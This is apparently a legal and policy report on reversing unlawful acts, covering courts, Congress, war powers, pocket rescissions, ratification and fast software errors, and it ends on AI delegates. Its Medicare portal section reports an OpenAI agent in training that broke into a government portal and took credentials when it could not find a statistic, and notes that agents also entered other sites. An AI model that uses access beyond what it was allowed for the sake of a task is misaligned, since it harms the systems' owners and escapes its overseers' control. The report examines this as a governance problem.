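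A defender of money remedies could reply that having to pay does restrain officials if the amount is large enough. The government repaid more in customs duties than it collected in May, June and July 2026, and it has spent months trying to limit what it owes, so the cost evidently matters to it. Money judgments are also easier to enforce than many injunctions. Congress created a permanent fund that pays most judgments against the United States, so a winning plaintiff rarely depends on the cooperation of the officials who broke the law. By contrast, the contempt inquiry into the deportation flights has produced no penalty.

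This reply is convincing for unlawful taxes and tariffs, where a refund takes back roughly what the government gained. It does not work for most deportations and dismissals, because immunity means the government pays nothing or only some back pay. Making officials pay personally would deter them more, but they might then avoid lawful decisions that could get them sued, which is the main reason courts give for immunity. A safer change would be to let more people claim damages from the government itself, which for federal wrongs requires an act of Congress.

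## Can a legislature undo what has been done?

Besides letting people sue for damages, Congress can change the law that courts apply, pay people whom no court could compensate, order companies to separate, or approve an unlawful act afterwards. It does not need a plaintiff with standing. During the Second World War the US government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. When survivors sued for damages in the 1980s, the courts held that they were too late. In 1988 Congress apologised and granted each survivor $20,000, which about 82,000 people received.

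That took more than four decades, whereas Judge Boasberg protected five Venezuelans within hours of their complaint. Both houses have to pass a bill in identical form before it goes to the president. The Speaker largely controls what the House votes on, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Congress can still act quickly. When a judge blocked the national do-not-call list in September 2003, both houses voted almost unanimously within two days to pass a bill rescuing it. Congress is usually slow because its members disagree, and they nearly always disagree about a president's most contested acts.

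### The votes it takes

In 1974 an immigration judge let Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the United States. The law allowed either house of Congress to cancel such a decision on its own, and the House did so the next year. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held this "legislative veto" unconstitutional because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

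Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 statutes with similar provisions. Congress had often granted presidents broad powers on the understanding that it could block particular uses of them. After *Chadha*, presidents kept the powers, but Congress could block their use only by passing a law, which the president could veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

| If every member votes | House | Senate |
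|---|---|---|
| Authorise a president's act in advance, or approve it afterwards | 218 | 51, or 60 to end debate |
| Reverse the act over a veto | 290 | 67 |

Suppose 250 representatives and 58 senators oppose something the president wants to do. They can block it if he needs Congress's approval first. If he has already acted, they have to pass a law to undo it, and they need 40 more representatives and nine more senators to override his veto. He can therefore keep what he has done with the support of 34 senators. A law to remove the White House ballroom, which the government is building without a vote of Congress, would face the same obstacle.

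In 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to spend more on a border wall than Congress had approved. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the measure, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. PolitiFact lists two more resolutions from his first term, one on the war in Yemen and one on war with Iran, that passed both houses but failed because he vetoed them and Congress did not override him.

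Congress has more leverage when the president needs something from it. Anderson recounts in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026) that the members who lost the Yemen vote later put some limits into annual defence bills, and that Trump accepted them because he needed the rest of the legislation. But such bargaining works only on conduct that is still going on.

### The 60-day clock

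The War Powers Resolution of 1973 was meant to make a president stop fighting if Congress did nothing. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Unless Congress authorises the fighting, the president must end it within 60 days of the date the report was due, with up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. Congress can also order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but the president does not sign. Most lawyers think *Chadha* made that provision unconstitutional, though Anderson notes that nobody has tested it in court.

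A 60-day limit does not restrain an operation that lasts one night. On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Five days later the Senate voted to advance a resolution against further military action there without Congress's approval, with five Republicans in favour, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Senate Moves to Limit Trump on Venezuela*. Trump then pressured the five Republicans, and two changed sides.

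On 14 January Senator James Risch objected that the resolution no longer qualified for a fast-track vote because US forces were not fighting in Venezuela. According to The Signal's *Senate shelves bill to block military action in Venezuela* (2026), he argued that the War Powers Resolution does not allow a measure about future action unless hostilities are under way. The Senate split 50–50, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie in Risch's favour. NOTUS explains that losing the fast track let Republicans block a final vote on the resolution.

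Risch's objection resembles mootness without the exceptions courts have developed. A judge might have asked whether the dispute was capable of repetition yet evading review, and a surprise raid fits that description well. On Risch's reading, Congress cannot use the fast track before a raid, because hostilities have not begun, or after it, because they are over. Even if the resolution had passed, it would not have reversed the capture.

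The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, so the War Powers deadline fell on 1 May. The day before the deadline, the Senate voted 50 to 47 against ending the war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026). On 1 May, Trump told Congress that the hostilities "have terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. Democrats answered that a US naval blockade was still in place, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026).

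In June both houses passed a concurrent resolution directing the president to withdraw from the Iran war, the first time they had done so since 1973, according to Zengerle (2026) in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. A White House official told reporters that the resolution had no force of law and had passed only because two Republicans were absent (Al-Monitor, 2026). Its sponsor, Representative Gregory Meeks, insisted that it was binding (Defense One, 2026).

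By late July the conflict was escalating again. A defendant who stops the challenged conduct must show that he will not resume it, but Trump did not have to show anyone that the hostilities were over for good. On 19 November the Senate rejected, by 51 votes to 48, another resolution that the House had adopted, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to fall far short of the votes needed to override a veto.

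Anderson still thinks resolutions without the force of law matter. Government lawyers defend a president's power to use force partly by citing Congress's long acquiescence, and a vote of both houses is good evidence that Congress has not acquiesced. Some courts have suggested that they might hear a war powers case if the two branches reached an open impasse. Such a resolution could help Congress in a later dispute, though it gives no remedy for strikes that have already taken place.

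### Letting the money expire

A president can also defeat a decision of Congress by waiting. Congress usually gives agencies money for a fixed period, after which they cannot make new commitments with it. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds can send Congress a request and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it. If Congress does not pass a law cancelling the funds, the president must release them. In a "pocket rescission", the president sends the request so late that the funds expire before the 45 days end.

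On 28 August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel nearly $5 billion in foreign aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*. The money would expire when the fiscal year ended 33 days later, at least 12 days before he had to release it. Three weeks before the request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, had written in *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* (2025) that the law does not allow a president to withhold money until it expires.

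Aid organisations were already suing, and on 3 September a judge ordered the government to commit about $10.5 billion before the deadline. The government said it would commit $6.5 billion of this, but asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order for the $4 billion covered by Trump's request. The Court agreed on 26 September in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). The majority's preliminary view was that the 1974 Act probably prevented private organisations from bringing this kind of suit, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the organisations.

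Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, pointed out that the money would expire within days, so the order kept it from the recipients "for all time". The Act provides that nothing in it affects the claims of "any party to litigation concerning any impoundment", and the government had accepted a month earlier that such suits were possible. More than 60 suits by states, organisations and individuals had helped to defeat President Nixon's withholding of funds in the 1970s, and Kagan thought Congress had wanted to keep such suits available.

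The Act lets the head of the GAO sue, but he must first notify Congress and then wait for 25 days of its session, which would have left him a few days at most in 2025.

The money had lapsed by 1 October, according to Fodera's *SCOTUS Stays Injunction Requiring $4 Billion in Foreign Aid*. An agency can use expired funds only for commitments it has already made, and after five years the Treasury cancels what is left. Courts have sometimes ordered agencies to spend lapsed money when the plaintiffs sued and sought an injunction in time, as the aid organisations had. But a year later, *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (Executive Watch, 2026) reported that the cancellation had stood and that the Supreme Court had never decided whether the tactic was legal.

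By then the White House was using it again. On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, it announced that it was cancelling more funds, including money for health and education. Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026) put the total at $810 million and reported that Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the move illegal. This time the GAO could not sue before the year ended, because it had to wait 25 days.

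Pocket rescissions favour the president even more than the veto does. Congress had already voted for this money, and he cancelled it without winning a vote in either house. Congress could put the same sum in its next spending bill, and he might find that bill hard to veto, but he could withhold the money again the following September.

### Approval after the fact

Congress sometimes chooses to approve what a president has already done. When the Civil War began in April 1861, Congress was not in session, and Abraham Lincoln summoned it for 4 July. Before it met, he blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and navy, spent $2 million without an appropriation and let the army hold some prisoners without court review. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and spend money. Lincoln told Congress that he had taken some of these steps, "whether strictly legal or not", out of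 public necessity, and that he trusted it to ratify them.

On 6 August 1861 Congress declared Lincoln's military orders as valid as if it had authorised them in advance. By then the volunteers were in camp and had fought a major battle, and Congress could hardly have refused to approve the orders without dismantling an army in the middle of a war. It did not expressly approve the detentions, and passed a separate law on them in 1863.

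The owners of several ships seized in the blockade argued that the early captures were unlawful. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court ruled against most of them, five to four. It held that the president could resist an insurrection without waiting for Congress, and added that Congress's approval would have cured any defect. The dissenters thought Congress could not later validate captures that were void when the navy made them.

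The Court went further in *United States v. Heinszen* (1907). The government had collected tariffs in the Philippines on a president's order, the Court had held them unlawful, and importers were suing for refunds. Congress then ratified the tariffs, and the Court held that this defeated the pending claims. On that reasoning, Congress could probably have approved Trump's emergency tariffs after the Court struck them down in 2026, and saved the government most of the $166 billion it had to refund.

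Ratification is useful when a real emergency arises before a legislature can meet. It also gives a president with a friendly majority a reason to act first. He needs no more votes afterwards than he would have needed before, and some members who would have refused permission will not vote to undo the result.

### Limits on laws that reach back

The Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which punish people for something that was not a crime when they did it or increase the penalty afterwards. Someone who exploits a gap in the criminal law is therefore safe from prosecution for that act even if Congress later closes the gap. But since *Calder v. Bull* (1798) the Supreme Court has applied the ban only to punishment, so it does not protect a merger or a building permit from a retroactive law.

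The government must also pay for property it takes. If a legislature took the plot that the young couple had bought next to Mrs Hale, it would have to pay them what the plot was worth. Courts usually uphold laws that impose new costs for past conduct, but in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down such a law as applied to a company that had left coal mining in 1965. The law would have made the company pay tens of millions of dollars for retired miners' health care.

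Congress cannot reopen a final judgment between private parties. In 1991 the Supreme Court set a short deadline for certain securities fraud suits, and a court dismissed Ed Plaut's suit against Spendthrift Farm as too late. Plaut did not appeal. Congress then passed a law reviving suits like his, but in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order courts to reopen their final judgments. Congress can still change the law for pending cases, including those on appeal, so a defendant who has won remains exposed to a new law until the judgment is final.

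However, the government can waive a court judgment it has won. In 1978 Congress let the Sioux, who had already lost in court, sue again over the United States' taking of the Black Hills in 1877. They won $17.1 million plus a century of interest, but have refused the money because they want the land.

### A bill to undo mergers

Five Democratic senators led by Cory Booker want Congress to order merged companies to separate. On 29 April 2026, they introduced the *CLEAN Mergers Act* (S. 4434), which covers mergers completed during Trump's second term, from 20 January 2025 to 19 January 2029. Courts normally order a divestiture only after someone has proved that a merger was unlawful, but this bill would require the companies to justify staying merged.

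Companies that had completed a merger worth $10 billion or more would have to undo it 180 days after the bill became law, unless they proved to a court that the merger met a list of conditions. For example, the merger must not have left them with more than 30 per cent of any market or led to a significant fall in output. Their lawyers must also not have offered free legal work in connection with a settlement with the government.

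For smaller deals, federal agencies or state attorneys general could look for signs of improper influence, such as a president's public preference for one buyer or approval against a civil servant's written advice. Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna would be one of these smaller deals. If there was a reasonable basis to find such a sign, the companies would have to separate unless they could show by clear and convincing evidence that the sign was absent or immaterial.

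A company that knowingly refused could owe $100,000 a day or 5 per cent of the deal's value, whichever was greater. For a $10 billion merger, 5 per cent is $500 million, and the daily penalty would take more than 13 years to reach that amount.

Senator Booker's office says the bill would restore the integrity of antitrust enforcement. Political interference in merger reviews would be a good reason to look at them again, but parts of the bill are too blunt. One condition of the exemption requires companies to have met the terms of any earlier approval "without any accusation of circumvention", so a false accusation might disqualify them. Companies that had settled with the government through a final court judgment would probably also cite *Plaut*. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed, because the bill would create a new duty to divest as well as revisiting old cases.

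The bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to the tracking site Modern Action. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in a Senate their party controls, but Trump could veto it. A later president could still sign it in 2029, given the dates it covers. By then some of these companies would have been combined for four years, and the bill's requirement to hold businesses separate applies only to large mergers completed after it becomes law.

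## How have acts done by software at high speed been reversed?

Software can finish an act long before anyone could ask a judge to stop it, but that speed does not always make the act harder to undo. Stock exchanges once cancelled more than 20,000 trades within hours, while the lawsuit that made the door manufacturer JELD-WEN sell a factory took more than eight years.

| Episode | Acts and time taken | Time until people noticed | Who could reverse them | Share reversed |
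|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | More than 20,000 trades at extreme prices in 20 minutes | Minutes | Exchanges and the industry's regulator | All of those trades, but few others |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over 4 million trades in 45 minutes | Minutes | Exchanges | Trades in six stocks |
| The DAO, 2016 | Theft of 3.6 million ether in several hours | Hours | Users of Ethereum, acting together | All of it, on one of two ledgers |
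| Michigan benefits, 2013–15 | About 40,000 fraud findings in 22 months | More than a year | The state agency and the courts | About 85 per cent |
| Student records, 2025 | Thousands of terminations in a few weeks | Days | Immigration officials and the courts | Nearly all |
| Humanities grants, 2025 | About 1,400 cancellations in days | At once, though the chatbot's role took months to emerge | The agency and the courts | A judge ruled against the cancellations after 13 months |
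| Medicare portal, 2026 | One break-in, in about an hour | Up to 54 days | Nobody | None |

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 a fund manager used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market. TraderPlanet identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed. The program matched its sales to the volume of trading and ignored the price, so it sold faster when other firms' programs raised the volume by trading the contracts back and forth. Share indices that were already down 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Many buyers withdrew, and shares in some sound companies briefly sold for a penny.

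FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 20,000 orders in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60 per cent away from their 2.40 p.m. levels. After the market closed, the exchanges and Finra, the industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel these trades under rules on "clearly erroneous" prices, but many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

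No court could have cancelled these trades in an evening. Someone would have had to sue, thousands of buyers and sellers would have needed notice, and a judge would have wanted to know who was at fault. The exchanges' members had accepted the cancellation rules in advance, and the exchanges had only to compare two prices, without knowing what had caused the crash. Federal regulators did not publish their final findings on the cause until 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

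The exchanges could also cancel a bad trade before anyone had paid for it, because in 2010 American buyers and sellers swapped shares for money three business days after a trade. They had little reason to fear lawsuits, either. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that Nasdaq was immune from a claim by a fund that blamed its losses on Nasdaq's delay in announcing some cancellations.

The 60 per cent rule let the exchanges act quickly, but it was crude. If a share stood at $40 at 2.40 p.m., the exchanges cancelled an automatic sale at $15.90 but let one at $16.10 stand, leaving the investor $23.90 worse off. Most of the damage came from smaller price falls, which the rule did not cover. As a rough illustration, Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, later said that individual investors would have lost more than $200 million if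 their automatic sell orders had gone through at just 10 per cent below the closing price.

Cancellation also hurt people who had relied on a trade. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of those $40 shares at $10 and sold them at $35 a few minutes later, for an apparent profit of $25,000. The exchanges would have cancelled the purchase but not the sale, leaving the trader owing 1,000 shares. Buying them at $38 the next morning would have turned the profit into a loss of $3,000. FOW reports that during the crash, firms whose systems had shut down considered the risk that their trades might be cancelled when deciding whether to start trading again. The prospect of cancellation therefore discouraged some of the buyers the market needed.

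A five-second pause stopped the fall. The futures exchange's own software halted trading in the index contract at 2.45 p.m., and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause worked like a very short stay that nobody had to apply for.

### Knight Capital

After the flash crash, regulators replaced much of the exchanges' discretion over which trades to cancel with fixed thresholds. For an incident involving more than 20 securities, the threshold became 30 per cent. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* welcomed the prospect of clearer rules.

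Knight Capital, a large trading firm, ran into that threshold two years later. It had installed new software for routing customers' orders, but a technician missed one of its eight servers, which still contained a disused function. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, that server began sending out orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

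Knight's staff knew something was wrong but could not identify the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. The SEC noted that Knight's systems had sent staff emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had come in.

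The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least 30 per cent. Knight Capital wanted more trades cancelled, but regulators kept to the published rule. The firm lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued it with $400 million in return for most of the company.

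The exchange could have reversed these trades as easily as those of 2010, because it had the same records and the same three days to act. It had good reason not to, since most of the people on the other side had traded at ordinary prices and could not have known that a faulty program was buying or selling. Cancelling would have moved the loss from the firm that made the mistake to the people it traded with, and given firms less reason to test their software.

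### The DAO

Unlike a stock exchange, Ethereum, a digital ledger that records payments in a currency called ether, was designed to work without anyone in charge. Thousands of computers keep copies of the ledger and apply the same rules, so no single operator can alter a balance.

In 2016 investors put about $150 million of ether into The DAO, a fund that existed as a program on Ethereum. On 17 June someone exploited a flaw in that program and over several hours took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. People noticed while it was happening, but no one had the authority to freeze the account. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether somewhere safer. The program's rules kept the thief from spending the ether for about four weeks, which gave people some time to respond.

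Ethereum's developers offered a new version of the software that would transfer about 12 million ether, including the stolen ether, to a program from which The DAO's investors could withdraw their money. The new version left all other transactions unchanged. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, and investors could recover one ether for every 100 DAO tokens.

Some users refused to accept the change. They argued that the point of such a ledger was that nobody could rewrite it, and The DAO's terms had told investors that its code took precedence over any description of it. They also argued that if a majority could move one person's ether because it disapproved of how he got it, a government might press for the same to be done to someone else. About 87 per cent of an informal vote favoured the change, but the dissenters doubted that this was a mandate because the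 voters held only around 6 per cent of all ether. They kept running the old software, and their version of the ledger, on which the thief still had the ether, became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

The objection about precedent still has some force, even though the refund succeeded. The next large request failed. In November 2017 a user accidentally froze about 514,000 ether belonging to customers of Parity, a software company. In a 2018 vote, about 55 per cent opposed a proposal to release it, and nobody carried the proposal out. Parity's customers were at least as innocent as The DAO's investors. But The DAO had held about 14 per cent of all ether, while the frozen sum was around half a per cent, so far fewer users had a stake in getting it back. A court would have had to treat the two groups alike or explain why it did not.

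### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It compared what people reported on their benefit claims with employers' records, often spreading a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over 13 weeks. A worker who earned $6,000 in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February would appear to have earned about $460 a week throughout the quarter.

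The software then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, it issued a finding of fraud. No employee had to look at the case. The penalty was usually four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so a person who had supposedly received $2,000 too much owed $10,000 before interest. The agency could collect by taking wages and tax refunds.

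Many people learned of the finding only when their money was taken, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings later that year. It eventually reviewed 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and concluded that about 85 per cent were wrong. Employee involvement evidently helped, but 44 per cent of the 22,589 findings in which employees had played some part were still wrong.

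The agency refunded about $21 million. It could do so because, as with the tariffs, it knew whom it had charged and how much. The refunds did not undo the bankruptcies and lost homes that some people had suffered in the meantime. In 2022 Michigan's highest court held, four to three, that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating its constitution. The state settled that case for $20 million, seven years after its software stopped making findings on its own.

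### Student records

The federal government moved much faster in spring 2025, when officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI database of people who have had contact with the police. They got about 6,400 matches, some of them for charges that prosecutors had dropped. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then terminated thousands of students' records in SEVIS, the database that shows whether a foreign student may be in the country.

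Only the matching was automated. People decided what to do with the results, but with very little thought. In one case before a federal judge in Washington, documents showed that an official received a spreadsheet of 734 students and replied within a day with an instruction to terminate all of them. One was a student in Texas whose reckless driving charge a court had dismissed.

Universities found the terminated records by checking the database, and students often heard from their university rather than from the government. The students had to stop working and risked detention. More than 100 lawsuits followed within weeks, and judges issued restraining orders in over 50 of them. The students could easily show irreparable harm, since they were about to lose a degree or be deported. On 25 April, about a month after the terminations began, the government told the courts that it would restore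 the records, including those of students who had not sued. It later backdated the corrections so that the records showed no gap.

The orders were easy to obey because ICE controlled the database and could restore a record with a few keystrokes. But the State Department had separately revoked many of the students' visas, and restoring a record did not reinstate a visa. Students with revoked visas who had already gone home in alarm still needed new visas to return.

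### Humanities grants

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and archives, cancelled about 1,400 grants worth more than $100 million. Grantees learned of the cancellations by email. Testimony and documents in a lawsuit by scholarly associations and authors later showed how officials had chosen many of the grants to cancel.

Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants. They asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each one related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, a term they did not define. One project it flagged was a museum's new heating and cooling system. The employees compiled the lists, the endowment's acting chairman deferred to them, and people, not the chatbot, sent the letters cancelling the grants.

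Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the grant cancellations were unconstitutional. The government could not shift responsibility to the chatbot, because officials had chosen to use it. The ruling took 13 months, compared with one month for the student records. A student could get an emergency order by pointing to an imminent deportation, whereas lost funding looks like harm that money can repair later. The government had also argued that grant disputes belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The chatbot sped up only the first stage of the process, but it let two people go through a list that specialists would have needed weeks to assess.

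### The Medicare portal

Unlike these programs, an AI agent, which decides on each step of a task itself, chose its own target in Australia in June 2026. During internal training, OpenAI had asked the agent, a model that lacked the safeguards of its public products, to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. When the agent could not find the figure, it gained unauthorised access to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

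Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
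| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. It then waited four more weeks before writing to an address meant for tips from the public. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also accessed the sites of three other agencies. OpenAI told one on 10 September, another on the 18th and the last on the 24th.

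The notice was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc, describing the company's fuller account later that month, lists login credentials among the things the model took. For a while, outsiders could not tell whether a break-in had happened. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) reported on 25 September that researchers thought the website might have directed the agent to the data, and reported that neither side had released the agent's logs. Three days later, OpenAI accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had used the sites in unauthorised ways.

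Services Australia could fix the weakness, but nobody could undo the access. OpenAI said the models had taken no records about individual patients, which is the main reason so little needed repair. It apologised, promised a taskforce of local experts and offered credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defence. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded it had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

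The government's response mostly concerned future incidents. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this. It recommended considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

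Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers accepted all 18 recommendations and planned a regulator that could impose large penalties. Officials will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor and did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

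### What made reversal possible

The reversals that worked best were made while the people correcting the problem could still reach what was in dispute. The exchanges cancelled trades before settlement, Ethereum's users moved ether that the thief could not yet spend, and ICE corrected entries in its own database. In all three, people noticed the problem within days and had a complete record of what the software had done, so one decision could correct every case without a separate hearing for each person.

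Good records and the power to act are not enough without early discovery. Michigan's agency had both, yet people lost wages because of its findings for almost two years, since those who knew something was wrong were scattered and many had missed their chance to appeal. Knight's trades met all of these conditions, but most of them stood because reversing them would have been unfair to the people on the other side.

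The Medicare breach met almost none of them. There was no certain way to recall what the agent had copied, and only the company responsible for the agent's acts had a full record of them. Services Australia did not know it had anything to reverse until the company chose to write to it.

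## Would AI delegates make finished acts the normal case?

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal did so once, and Services Australia learned of it 84 days later. An AI delegate is an AI system authorised to act for a person, company or government without approval of each act. It might handle a company's purchasing or an agency's benefit decisions all day. If it acted unlawfully, it could complete thousands of acts before anyone complained and a court could review them.

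The argument that this would become normal runs in four steps:

1. Delegates act quickly, and one owner can run many copies at once.
2. A court does nothing until someone discovers an act, works out who is responsible and sues.
3. Meanwhile, later acts build on earlier ones. A delegate resells the goods it has bought, and the new buyers make plans of their own.
4. By the time a judge makes a first order, there is a great deal to undo and many people rely on it.

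Most lawsuits already concern finished acts, such as a car crash or a broken contract, and damages deal with many of them reasonably well. Speed matters most in the smaller group of cases where the law has to stop an act beforehand because no later remedy is good enough. The demolition of Mrs Hale's house is one of these cases. With an AI delegate, the developer could have hired the demolition crew, agreed the sale of the plot and emptied its accounts in one evening instead of over three days. The crew would still have needed Saturday night to knock the house down. Delegates speed up the arrangements for a physical act far more than the act itself, so Hale would lose most of whatever warning the arrangements gave her.

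### Genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of AI system that act in the world. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has a standing mandate to pursue broad, possibly long-range objectives without waiting for further commands. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, points out that even an AI with an ordinary office job would be a sovereign.

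A genie's owner can check the result of one command before giving another, but how much this pause protects anyone depends on the size of the command. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) discusses an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. At an assumed 100 acts an hour for 90 days, a genie following that instruction would perform 216,000 acts before its first pause. In practice it would be a sovereign with a three-month mandate, and Bostrom thought the difference between genies and sovereigns was small.

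Current agents already work this way on a smaller scale. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that they treat a whole request as a single transaction. The user submits the request, the agent plans and acts until it finishes or fails, and the user regains control only after that. A user who sees a mistake halfway through can either wait for a result that may be wrong or interrupt the agent and lose the work.

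Bostrom also suggested that a genie or a sovereign could describe its actions before taking them. *Superintelligence 15* doubts that this preview would help much if the system misunderstood its owner's values. The system would have to compress a complicated future into a short conversation, and it could only point out features it already suspected the owner might dislike.

A more basic problem for a court is that the preview goes to the owner. An accurate preview of the demolition would have pleased the developer, but Hale was the one who needed it. The notices to the Venezuelan detainees in Texas helped because they went to the people at risk.

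### Counting the acts before an order

A simple model shows how the delay adds up:

**acts completed before an order = rate × (time to discovery + time to order)**

The states and DirecTV sued Nexstar on 18 March 2026, and the judge issued a restraining order nine days later, which is quick for a large case. If a delegate performed 100 unlawful acts an hour around the clock, someone sued the moment it started, and it stopped as soon as the judge told its owner to stop it, the same nine-day wait would allow 100 × 24 × 9, or 21,600 acts. The total would be higher if time passed before anyone noticed the acts and sued.

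An employee who performed ten such acts a day would have completed 90. To stop the delegate at 90, the judge would have to rule within 54 minutes of receiving the complaint. Judge Boasberg took several hours to protect the first five Venezuelans, which was exceptionally fast.

How soon someone notices can matter much more than how fast the court acts. If nobody noticed for 84 days, as in the Medicare case, the total would be 223,200. Cutting the court's time from nine days to one would reduce that total by less than 9 per cent, whereas noticing within a week would reduce it by 83 per cent.

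How serious this is depends on how many of the acts someone can undo. The shares below are assumptions, applied to the 21,600 acts in the first example.

| Assumed share of acts that someone can undo | Acts that stay done |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 216 |
| 95 per cent | 1,080 |
| 75 per cent | 5,400 |
| 50 per cent | 10,800 |
| 25 per cent | 16,200 |

Even at 99 per cent, the delegate leaves behind more than twice as many permanent acts as the employee performed altogether.

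The table treats each act as separate, which is too optimistic if later acts depend on earlier ones. Correcting an early mistake may then mean undoing everything built on it. If someone can undo each act with probability *u*, independently of the others, the chance of undoing a whole chain of *n* acts is *uⁿ*. With *u* at 99 per cent, that is about 90 per cent for a chain of ten acts but only 37 per cent for a chain of 100. With *u* at 95 per cent, the figures are 60 per cent and less than 1 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption, though, since changes to a single database with good backups, for example, will probably all be recoverable or all be lost.

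The count can also make the problem look worse than it is. One decision can correct any number of identical acts, which is how immigration officials restored thousands of student records. Acts that need individual attention take much longer to correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 21,600 would take 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of one person's working time.

### What happened while the copyright suits waited

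AI companies have already shown how much can be built on a disputed practice before a court rules on it. They trained their models on vast amounts of copyrighted text when it was uncertain whether fair use law allowed this. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and was still far from a trial court decision.

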